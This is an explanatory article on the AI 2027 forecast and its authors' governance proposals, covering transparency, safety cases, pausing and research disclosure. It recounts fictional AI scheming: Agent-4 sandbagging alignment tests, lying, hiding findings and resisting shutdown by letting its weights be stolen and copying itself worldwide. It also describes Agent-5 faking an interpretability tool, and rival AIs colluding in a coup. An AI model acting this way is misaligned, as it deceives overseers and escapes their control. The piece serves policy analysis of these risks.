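# The governance recommendations of the AI 2027 authors

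## What is AI 2027, and which recommendations came with it?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small US research nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a dated, step-by-step story about how artificial intelligence might develop over the following few years. In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry, uses its models to do AI research. Each model helps build the next, progress keeps accelerating (an "intelligence explosion"), and in December 2027 the company reaches superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Before then, China steals one model, Agent-2, and a later one, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to choose between racing on and slowing down, and *AI 2027* has an ending for each choice.

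AI 2027 is a forecast. Its authors have mostly made their recommendations for governments and AI companies elsewhere, in a series of texts that starts before the scenario and runs to December 2026.

### The authors and their method

The first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that he resigned partly because he was losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a blog post about what AI would look like by 2026. In it, he anticipated models that reason in writing before they answer, American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. Scott Alexander lists the post's errors in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. For instance, the export controls came in 2022, not 2024, and the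 expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

Alexander, one of the five authors, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style and takes no credit for the forecast. The other authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard. Lifland, Larsen and Dean have since published their own policy proposals.

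AI 2027 took more than half a year, according to AI Futures Project's launch post, *Our first project*. The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would follow and wrote the next period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays an actor such as a government or a company and pursues its goals, and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical AI work. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They added the slowdown ending later to depict a more hopeful course from roughly the same starting point.

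AI 2027's forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its later forecasts are less certain because they depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is far harder to predict. The authors thought the progress from research engineer to superintelligence could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. At the time of publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

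### The milestones and the AI research multiplier

AI 2027 describes four milestones in the intelligence explosion. The table below gives their dates in the race ending. The last column gives the AI research multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. The multiplier values come from the AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Multiplier |
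|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of an AI company's best engineer, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work of AI research, including choosing what to study | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
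| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

AI 2027 explains the multiplier using the example of OpenBrain in early 2026, when the company's multiplier is 1.5. This means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of current AI progress. The rest comes from using more compute (computing power) to train and run models. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore makes overall progress less than 1.5 times as fast. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, and compute keeps growing at its normal rate, AI 2027 estimates that overall progress is about 5 times as fast.

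The multiplier counts the time that experiments take to run as well as the time spent thinking and coding, so it is far lower than the size of the AI workforce might suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each at 30 times human speed, but its multiplier is only 4. Coding is no longer scarce by then, but research is still limited by compute for experiments and the judgement to pick good ones.

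A high multiplier also can't last forever. Suppose the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under ordinary human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings were left before research ran into diminishing returns and physical limits, progress would level off after 18 to 37 days.

The main consequence for policy is that calendar time becomes a poor guide to how much can change. OpenBrain's multiplier is about 50 in September 2027, so a one-month safety review would span about four years of algorithmic progress at the old human speed, and a two-month lead over a rival would be very large.

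### Where the recommendations are

AI 2027 aims for predictive accuracy and is, in its authors' words, "not a recommendation or exhortation". This also applies to the slowdown ending, which is easy to mistake for their plan because it ends well. In a note inside the scenario, they say they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they think slowing down is better than racing. They also promise policy recommendations in later work, "quite different from what is depicted here". At launch, however, the team expected to concentrate on forecasting and said only that it might also write about what should be done.

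These are the main policy texts, with the people who stand behind each:

- 15 October 2024: TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean W. Ball.
- 18 April 2025: *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), by Kokotajlo alone.
- 28 June 2025: AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*, in the name of the team.
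- 9 December 2025: *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation.
- 9 July 2026: AI 2040: Plan A, the organisation's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on its release.
- 5 August 2026: AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by five authors, Lifland, Larsen and Dean among them.
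- 30 September 2026: Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, in his own name.
- 10 November 2026: *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), by Lifland.
- 18 November 2026: *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean.

("AGI" in these titles is artificial general intelligence. In the April 2025 post Kokotajlo defines it as an AI at least as good as the best human specialists at every intellectual task, skill or job.)

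The AI Futures Project has also published shorter blog posts on single questions, such as *Make The Prompt Public* (17 May 2025) and a favourable review of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers (22 September 2025).

The TIME article came before the scenario and had a different purpose. Ball and Kokotajlo were trying to find common ground after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with both men, presents the article's four proposed requirements as a case of collaboration across political lines. Ball was not part of the AI 2027 team, and the article does not commit him to the scenario's forecast.

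Plan A, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", is the closest thing to an official programme. Like AI 2027, it is written as a scenario, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction.

The other texts carry less weight, as their writers mostly acknowledge. Marsh states that his views are not necessarily those of the organisation, although most of its employees tentatively agree with them. He adds that opinions inside the organisation vary on whether chip export controls are good or bad, so there is no team position to cite on that question. The August 2026 proposals were written by five people, who spent "the better part of a week" on them and hoped to have something more battle-tested within months. Lifland rates his confidence in the November disclosure proposal as "medium".

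The recommendations have also become more drastic. The AI Futures Project's June 2025 list of what a well-prepared world would look like included coordination between the United States and China, with slower development "if necessary for safety". By the autumn of 2026 the authors were calling for immediate intervention. Kokotajlo told the senators that companies should move compute away from automating AI research. On 1 December Lifland (2026) replied to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

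### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, while the team was working on Plan A, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* described how it tests policy ideas. The team takes a proposal and tries to write a plausible story in which adopting it makes the world better. At each step, it asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If the team can't write such a story, that's a big red flag.

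The common advice that America should beat China to AGI leaves open what America should do next, a question the post borrows from the essayist Gwern. Suppose the United States gets there a year early, and China responds with a national emergency programme. The American government could spend the year sabotaging Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Anybody who had to write the next chapter would notice that the advice doesn't cover this choice. Retraining programmes for displaced workers have a similar problem. In earlier waves of automation, people moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, but an AI that can do all office work might also solve robotics, and could then take the jobs the retrained workers had moved into.

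The method changed the authors' own plan, which is the best evidence that it is useful. In their draft of the new scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. When the authors asked how each side would know that the other was complying, they realised that much of the necessary verification technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed their real-world priorities, since research that a treaty will depend on has to start well before the treaty.

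The AI 2027 authors' treatment of legal liability is more contestable. They place a law that makes AI developers liable for harm into the scenario at the point where OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned and OpenBrain's Chinese competitor is two months behind. The law makes no difference there, because OpenBrain must either risk losing control of the AI or give up its lead, and the prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. But this shows only that liability fails in that scenario. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would imagine a scenario in which courts still function afterwards and companies have reason to fear them. The authors accept this, and also that a modest policy may be worth having even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. For modest policies, they suggest another check, which is to find a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how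 likely it is and how far one had to change the default picture of the future to get there.

A failed test counts against a policy only to the extent that one believes the scenario, and a pass is even weaker evidence in the policy's favor. The authors compare a pass to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand from every bidder but which isn't enough to win the contract. They also warn that people who write out a future in detail tend to overrate its probability, because events that are easy to imagine feel more likely. Brookings (2020) described a related hazard in a study of scenarios and forecasting. Planners who work from a single scenario are more prone to anchoring, which means they base all later estimates on the first one without going back to check it.

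The usual remedy is to use several scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can try a policy against each future. The AI Futures Project distinguishes this kind of scenario planning, which explores the range of possibilities, from scrutiny, which tests a particular plan. But it agrees that a good policy should work in many plausible worlds, and gives this as a reason to write more scenarios.

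The equilibrium question also has a weakness. A reader commented under the post that governments often act on ego or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The authors had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they wrote that actors may fail to follow their interests, but that the scenario should then give the reason explicitly. That rule is sensible, but it won't help much in predicting what a particular leader will do. Another weakness is that whoever writes the scenario also chooses the opponents' moves. Tabletop exercises help because other people play the opponents and have good reason to look for a way around the plan.

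Marsh used scenario scrutiny to filter policies for his guest post, and he was entirely comfortable with only a handful of specific proposals. He had doubts about others, including export controls. A larger American lead might leave more time for safety work, but it might also make the US government less willing to strike a deal with China.

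## How does the choice between racing and slowing down arise in the scenario?

The two endings of AI 2027 diverge at a vote in October 2027, when a new Oversight Committee decides whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that the company's own safety team suspects of working against it. The committee has weak evidence and little time, and a Chinese rival is close behind. This situation results largely from what companies and officials did, or failed to do, over the previous nine months.

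### From Agent-2 to the misalignment memo

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the secrecy starts in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The tests show that the model could do this, but not whether it would try to. OpenBrain cites the danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, but keeps using the model for its own research, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years.

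AI safety researchers had long worried that automated AI research might speed up inside a company, where outsiders couldn't follow it. OpenBrain instead treats a dangerous capability for AI research as a reason to tell the public less.

OpenBrain briefs the executive branch in February, since that is practically the only body that could still stop it. Officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking skills. A staffer's memo gives the President options ranging from business as usual to nationalisation, but his advisers from the tech industry talk him out of anything major, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. These come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. The government is now deeply involved in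 OpenBrain, but its first priority is preventing more theft.

In May the security drive starts to damage oversight. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a clearance within two months, though one spy still gets through the screening. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and staff who sympathise with AI safety, since this last group might become whistleblowers.

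OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the British government's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external deployment only, so the agreement does not cover models that stay inside the company. The British government therefore remains uninformed until August, when the White House gives its closest intelligence allies some information and limited access to Agent-3, hoping for goodwill in a possible conflict.

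By July the other American AI companies have products that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They see that they can't compete and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. It responds by selling a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. Outside evaluators get one week with this model before its release. One of them retrains it on public biological data and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making a bioweapon. The release goes ahead because the model resists attempts to misuse it as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers.

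Diplomacy between the US and China fails in August. American officials sketch an arms control treaty for AI, but they prefer to increase their lead. China has an obvious interest in a deal because it has 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all US companies together, but its overtures to American diplomats produce no agreement.

In September, OpenBrain's monitors find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-3, which tests it, finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, as though it had been trying to do them badly. Separate probes of its internal activity suggest that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but the safety team puts them together in a memo and asks the company to freeze Agent-4,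 go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but all the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, is two months behind.

### The Oversight Committee votes

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas. Foreign allies discover that the US government has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

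The White House responds by amending its existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. Several government employees sit on it alongside the company's leaders, who therefore help to judge their own project. According to AI 2027's summary of the story, the decision-makers also stand to lose a lot of power if research slows.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training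 and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, where nearly everyone dies, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, where humans survive and prosper. Two members changing their votes would be enough to switch from one ending to the other.

### What an earlier decision would have changed

In AI 2027, the choice between racing and slowing down comes in a vote over Agent-4, seven months after Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder in March. No one makes such a choice about Agent-3, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.

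A pause in March would have lost much less research. The loss is the length of the pause times the AI research multiplier at the time, measured in weeks of research at the old human speed.

| Month in 2027 | Multiplier | Cost of a four-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 16 weeks of progress |
| June | 10 | 40 weeks |
| August | 25 | 100 weeks, or about 2 years |
| September | 50 | 200 weeks, or almost 4 years |

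A four-week pause would give up four years of progress at September's pace, but OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent is measured in calendar time. In the scenario, DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. If DeepCent kept following OpenBrain's path two months late, it would need about two months to catch up with an OpenBrain that stood still, so a four-week pause would use up about half the lead. The loss might be smaller, because DeepCent has less compute and the authors expect the gap to lengthen if both sides keep going.

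The four years are also closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because OpenBrain is about to reach the limits of Agent-4's basic design and couldn't have kept up that pace for long. A pause only postpones the research, but OpenBrain can't get back its position relative to DeepCent.

The date also matters because Agent-2 reasons in written English, which researchers can read. Agent-3 is the first model to use what the authors call neuralese: it passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which can carry over a thousand times more information than a word but are hard for humans to interpret. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 is plotting against its developers, and by September it also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. People who stepped in before March could have kept the models' reasoning readable, and they wouldn't have had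 to plan Agent-4's shutdown on a network it guarded. The authors say the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English.

The case for stopping was much weaker in March, when there was no memo or sign of sabotage and China had stolen Agent-2 only the month before. Anyone who proposed a pause would have had to argue from what the next model might be like. An early pause would be less disruptive, but it would have to come before the evidence that could persuade a reluctant committee. A company or government that wanted to pause early would probably have to agree in advance which capabilities call for a halt.

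### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the model specification and retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 is now more careful. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

The Oversight Committee could still stop the project, but it now depends on Agent-5 for its information. Agent-5 knows what evidence would lead the members to stop the project and makes sure it never appears. It even builds a fake interpretability tool, supposedly able to reveal what a model is thinking, which works in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

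Another chance to slow down comes in November, when DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause, and most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that it makes no sense to stop while winning, and he agrees. Over the next two years, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart gain control of industry and weapons, then secretly agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost all humans with biological weapons.

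### The slowdown ending, step by step

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain first takes the small step of locking the memory bank that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, without shutting Agent-4 down straight away. The copies now have to send each other ordinary messages in English, which weaker models can read. Agent-4 has already told many lies, and separate copies have to invent new ones to protect the old. The safety team collects these lies and uses them to train a lie detector.

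OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers to join the ten or so it already has on the project, which multiplies its expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. The researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolate them, and question each one about the same past research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict each other under follow-up questions because they can't agree on a story. The researchers learn that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings, and has hidden this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. This finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down.

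The next model, Safer-1, has to reason in English, and its trainers don't reward it for thoughts that look nice, since that would teach it to disguise them. It is a weaker researcher than Agent-4, with a research multiplier of 20 rather than 70. It is still misaligned, because it was trained in much the same way as Agent-4. But it can't plot at any length without someone noticing, and the researchers can see in detail how its goals differ from the ones they intended.

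America pools its compute to protect its shrinking lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to close the main AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. This works only because the rival chief executives accept token payments and don't sue, in return for joining the project's leadership.

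By December the lead is gone, and DeepCent's models are about as capable as OpenBrain's. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency. Engineers think the technology for the two sides to check on each other looks promising, but neither government trusts it enough or wants to be seen giving in, so they reach no agreement.

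OpenBrain keeps going with five times DeepCent's compute. Hundreds of researchers test training methods on Safer-1, reading its thoughts to see which goals took hold, and in January 2028 they produce Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-3 goes back to a more powerful, opaque design, on the theory that Safer-2 can read what humans can't. In April, Safer-3 helps build Safer-4, which is superintelligent. The safety case for Safer-4 (the structured argument that it won't cause a catastrophe) seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it. Some human researchers beg for more time but don't get it because DeepCent is too close.

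The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. Research continues throughout, but the committee changes which model does it and who monitors the work.

The rivalry with China ends when the American and Chinese AIs make a deal. DeepCent used an alignment method that only seemed to work, and its model secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of outer space. Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House. The two AIs use a public peace treaty, enforced by a jointly designed AI, as cover for their bargain. Around 2030, the AIs arrange a bloodless coup that brings down China's government, and countries join a world government that carries the United Nations name but is obviously under American control.

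Most people in this future are rich and safe, but the Oversight Committee controls the AIs. It now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It limits itself in some ways. The full committee must approve changes to the model specification, and members can read each other's AI conversation logs, so no one can secretly use superintelligence to plot against colleagues. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AIs, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle if it didn't.

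The authors don't think this arrangement can last. People would eventually notice who holds power and demand it back, and the committee would have to give it up or subvert democracy to keep it. Both outcomes seem plausible to them, and the happy ending leaves open which one happens. If some members objected to a power grab, they could alert Congress, and a divided committee couldn't turn all the AIs against Congress. But the members would have the easiest route to permanent power in history, and some might fear what investigators would find if they gave up power.

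### Luck

The most obvious objection to the slowdown ending is that too many things have to go right, and the authors agree. In their closing note, they attribute the good outcome to factors including "luck, rude awakenings, pivots" and decent people winning power struggles, and say it depends on optimistic technical assumptions. They also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4.

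The slowdown ending in AI 2027 depends on seven things. Someone has to detect the scheming, and someone has to leak the memo even though OpenBrain has got rid of likely whistleblowers. The committee has to vote to slow down, rival companies have to hand over their compute, the new training method has to work, China has to hold back from war, and the committee has to leave the election alone. If each had an 80% chance, to pick a number for illustration, and they were independent, all seven would happen about one time in five. They aren't independent, since a scare big enough to move the committee might also move the companies, but this ending is clearly a poor thing to plan on.

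The authors wrote it anyway because they believe that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like it. They invite those companies to publish their own scenarios. Most of the people they have talked to at leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown.

### An AI that resists shutdown

A more specific complaint is that Agent-4 lets humans switch it off even though it is a superhuman hacker in charge of network security. AI 2027 says in a footnote that escaping would probably do Agent-4 more harm than good, because someone might notice, but that this could be wrong.

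One reader suggested that Agent-4 could instead have planted a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal its weights, or swayed the committee by leaking damaging facts about its more cautious members. An author of the scenario called this the best objection so far. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics, and that if it did manipulate the committee, the result would be the scenario's race ending, which the authors had already written. He also hoped that the committee would lock the memory bank before Agent-4 heard about the plan. The reader pointed out that locking it takes planning and testing on systems that Agent-4 guards.

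The reader made the stronger argument, and Kokotajlo has since accepted its main point. Commenting on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), he admits it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and says that realistically it would probably find some way to fight.

That follow-up scenario describes what such a fight could look like. Its main author, Steven, wrote it in a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him choose the events. In the scenario, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the theft. In China it allies with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. Meanwhile, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its records, and the results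 are ambiguous. The government still makes the right decision and shuts Agent-4 down because it judges that the model is more likely than not to be misaligned.

By then it is too late, because Agent-4 has copied itself onto computers around the world. It publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. After an Iranian drone attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the AIs negotiate a settlement. Its first stage requires shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Under the settlement, humanity keeps Earth and a quarter of space, and the two misaligned AIs get the rest.

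This compares one invented story with another, so it can't show how a real AI would behave. It does show how much the slowdown ending depends on October being early enough. If Agent-4 resists, a sound vote in October might come too late, which strengthens the case for deciding in the spring.

### Several companies in the lead

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind, which gives one committee at one company control over the most advanced AI. The follow-up scenario puts two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. With rivals that close, a vote to slow OpenBrain would mostly just let one of them overtake it. A slowdown would require the government to restrain all the companies together or merge them, as it does in both stories.

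Steven nevertheless argues that a closer race has some advantages. Competition pushes companies to sell powerful models sooner, so the public and the government learn earlier what AI can do. In his story, a model called Neuro-2 speeds up a hospital's medication software by removing a safety check, and four patients die. The outcry leads Congress to require companies to hand over their models for national security testing, months before the Agent-4 memo leaks. With more companies, it is also more likely that one of them gets alignment right, as Elara-3's developers do.

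He accepts that tighter competition would normally leave less compute for safety. He gives this little weight because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in the original story, so there is little to cut. His conclusion also depends on his being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. A closer race also makes a misaligned AI more likely, and in his story humanity loses three quarters of space because of Agent-4 and its Chinese ally.

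### Is it a story about beating China?

Some readers concluded from AI 2027 that America must win the race. One critic observed that only an American AI is ever aligned, while the Chinese one is misaligned in both endings, which makes keeping AI safe and keeping America ahead look like the same goal. The plot partly supports this reading. Much of it concerns spies and the balance of compute, and in the slowdown ending the President picks a strategy of "We win, they lose", which more or less succeeds. Vice President JD Vance, who read the scenario, has asked whether China would pause if America did.

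Yet the race ending is a poor argument for racing. America is winning when the President turns down the treaty, and its citizens die along with everyone else. China's AI is misaligned because DeepCent, too, was afraid to fall behind. In the slowdown ending, America's willingness to give up its lead makes a safe AI possible, although its huge advantage in compute lets it recover afterwards. A reader could reasonably conclude from that ending that America needs a large lead in order to be cautious, but neither ending implies that it should simply go faster.

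The authors reply that they were predicting, and that they hope none of it comes true. Kokotajlo has described the government in AI 2027 as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, not as a model of what a competent one would do. Their July 2026 plan also differs from the slowdown ending. In that ending, the President gathers most of the leading companies' compute into OpenBrain, while the plan, Axios reported, would spread power across more companies and countries.

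## What should AI companies disclose about their most capable systems?

In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 only from a leaked memo, nine months after OpenBrain started keeping its best models to itself. The scenario's authors have proposed several ways to make such information public sooner. The mildest proposal, from 2024, is for companies to announce when a model has reached a major new capability. The most radical, from 2026, is for them to publish almost all of their research.

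### Four measures from 2024

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball disagreed about SB 1047, but they agreed that a democracy can't decide how to regulate AI if hardly anyone knows what the companies are building. People might pass harmful laws out of ignorance, or do nothing when they ought to act. In their article for TIME, they proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

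- A company tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. It says what the model can do, but not how the company achieved it. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- A company publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- A company publishes its safety cases, including those for internal models, with sensitive parts redacted.
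- Employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks get legal protection, starting from the text of SB 1047.

The capability announcements are meant to stop a company from building something world-changing that only its own staff and a few senior officials know about. In the AI 2027 scenario, such a rule might have required OpenBrain to reveal in January 2027 that Agent-2 could hack into servers and copy itself. But the rule relies on the company's own safety plan, so a company with a vague plan would have little to announce. If the announcements were anonymous, outsiders also wouldn't know whose safety case to read.

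Published safety cases guard against a few insiders overlooking a mistake in their own reasoning. Scientists and the public could point out the mistake, but the company could ignore them because no regulator would have to approve the safety case.

### The argument against secret training

In an April 2025 post for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo explained why he thinks secrecy is so dangerous. He guessed that companies were announcing new capabilities three to nine months after developing them. He expected this gap to grow once AI could do AI research, because fewer people would need to know about the newest model and the company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention.

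He expects the leaders to tell the White House anyway, out of self-interest. A President who learned about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already helping to protect it from Chinese spies would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

That would leave a few dozen people to find out whether the AI is trustworthy, and an even smaller group to decide what to do about the findings. The smaller group would have to decide, for instance, whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagree, and whether to spend months retraining a model so that people can read its thoughts. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They could use the laws of physics to calculate the risk, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will end up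 with.

He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If they do align it, they will have unprecedented power over everyone else. Even well-meaning leaders might hold on to that power, for example because they fear being tried for risks they took earlier.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would make things worse by intensifying the race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to find out through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from Stalin.

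His remedies start with chief executives promising in public not to train AGI in secret. Reporting rules would then make the promise hard to break:

- Once a company's models reach agreed scores on certain tests, it keeps a public leaderboard of its best internal results.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company is still using internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Its employees may criticise it publicly without asking permission.

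Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and looking for misalignment. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. He is more confident in his argument against secrecy than in any particular set of rules.

Companies have been more open about their general direction than the post might suggest. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive has publicly set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated researcher", and that Anthropic has published data on how well its models do its own staff's work. But outsiders can't check how far the companies have got in automating AI research or whether their newest models are safe, which is what Kokotajlo's decision-makers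 would be arguing about.

### The 2025 wish list

In June 2025 the whole AI Futures Project team described what a world ready for an intelligence explosion would look like. The team kept the earlier proposal that companies disclose the capabilities of their internal AI systems and added two more. Companies would report how much AI speeds up their research, using staff surveys and studies that measure the effect of AI help. Government agencies and nonprofits would regularly interview the companies' top researchers.

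These additions should let outsiders notice an intelligence explosion before it is well under way. Test scores measure what a model can do, but a research speedup gives a better idea of how much time is left. Interviews might reveal things that no reporting form covers. The list doesn't specify how often any of this should happen or which parts should be required by law.

The proposed safety case requirements are stricter than those in the TIME article. A company would have to argue either that its AIs aren't working against it, or that they couldn't put humanity on a catastrophic path even if they were. The second argument has to cover more than immediate damage. In AI 2027, when Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4, nothing visibly goes wrong, but humanity's position is already very precarious. Governments, academics and the public would examine the safety case, and the company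 would not develop or deploy better AIs if the case was too weak.

The list also includes a recommendation to log and monitor every query that a chief executive or the President makes to the models, so that neither could secretly use them to seize power.

### Total research transparency

Plan A goes much further. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo says companies should publish basically everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters. Conversations with customers would stay private.

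Plan A separates inference data centres, which run approved models for customers, from research data centres, which handle training and experiments and record everything that happens there. Anyone can ask for code, prompts or the AIs' written reasoning from these records. Members of the public can also buy compute in the research data centres and run experiments with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

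Under Plan A, the models' weights and some of the training data never become public, and even the companies' researchers can't look at them directly. To stop anyone from smuggling the weights out, the plan limits the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second. Users bid for this capacity, and a copy of whatever they take out goes into a free public database. At that rate, a description of a new algorithm might take only seconds to send because it fills a few megabytes, while ten terabytes of weights, for example, would take about 116 days even with no other traffic.

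Plan A favors disclosure mainly to prevent bad regulation. The American and Chinese governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which training methods to ban. If the evidence were secret, the only experts who knew it would work for the companies being regulated. The second reason is to prevent abuse of power, since a company would find it very hard to train a hidden loyalty into its models if outsiders could follow each step of the training.

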